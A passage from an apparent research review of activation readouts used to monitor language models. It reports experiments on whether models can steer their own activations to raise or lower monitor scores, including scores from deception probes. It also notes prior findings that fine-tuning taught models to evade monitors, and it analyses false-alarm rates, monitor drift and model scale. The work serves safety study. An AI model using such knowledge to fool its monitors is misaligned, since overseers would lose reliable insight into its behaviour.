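A readout would be less trustworthy if a model could change its activations without changing its text. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested this in ten open-weight models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a score from a model's activations on a sentence, showed the model the score, and told it to raise or lower that score over many turns. On their scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences.

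When the models wrote their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they could have learned from the feedback which sentences score well, without having any control over their own activations.

The researchers then supplied the same sentence at every turn, so the models could not choose their words. After 30 turns, scores under the instructions to raise and to lower the score differed by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. In the other seven models, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. These differences are averages over 42 readouts and are adjusted for changes that also occurred with random feedback.

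Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with eight models and six monitors, which were probes trained to detect deception and other concepts. Averaged across the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed. Qwen3.5 27B produced a difference of about one point, but only by raising the score, and only when the researchers did not explain what the score measured. Letting the models reason first did not give them lasting control over the score. Fine-tuning is a greater concern, since the researchers cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade monitors.

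Unintended drift was a much larger problem than deliberate control. Over a session, the monitors' scores for an unchanged sentence moved by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. A cut-off score chosen using single prompts may therefore fail late in a long conversation. All these readings come from sentences in the model's reply, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment at the final prompt position.

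### Rare prompts and false alarms

Most experiments use similar numbers of sensitive and control prompts, but sensitive prompts may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is sensitive, and a readout detects 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 prompts, it flags 95 of the 100 sensitive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 others. The share of alarms that are right is

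$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

or just under 2 per cent. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

The precision of Davaripour's detector depends heavily on the mix of prompts. On 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 controls, it gave 72 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. It detected 75 per cent of the shutdown scenarios and gave false alarms on 8.3 per cent of the controls. If those rates stayed the same but only 1 in 1,000 prompts were shutdown scenarios, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

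Such a readout can still narrow a search. In the first example, it discards about 95 per cent of the prompts and leaves 5,090 for a slower check. If a second detector had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 27 per cent of the prompts flagged by both would be sensitive. That percentage would probably be lower for two probes on the same activations, because they would share many errors.

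The usual test sets are too small to show that a readout's false-alarm rate is low enough. If a readout raises no false alarms on $n$ controls, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. For the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, that is 1.2 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 controls with no false alarms, and these controls would have to resemble the prompts the model receives in use.

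### The question of scale

Most of these results come from small models. Davaripour's model has 0.8 billion parameters, and those used by Braun and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Yang, Zhao and Li have between four and nine billion. The marker study used one model with 27 billion parameters, and the largest models in the tests of activation control have 32 billion. None of these experiments included the 2026 open-weight models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. Nanda's group fitted a J-lens to a model of that size but did not test whether the lens predicts refusals.

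The results on activation control are one reason to test larger models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model shifted their readings, while smaller models from the same families, with 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively, did not. Two comparisons with effects this small can't establish a trend, and Qwen3 32B, an older model, showed no control despite its size. Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out that larger and more capable models have more control over their activations.
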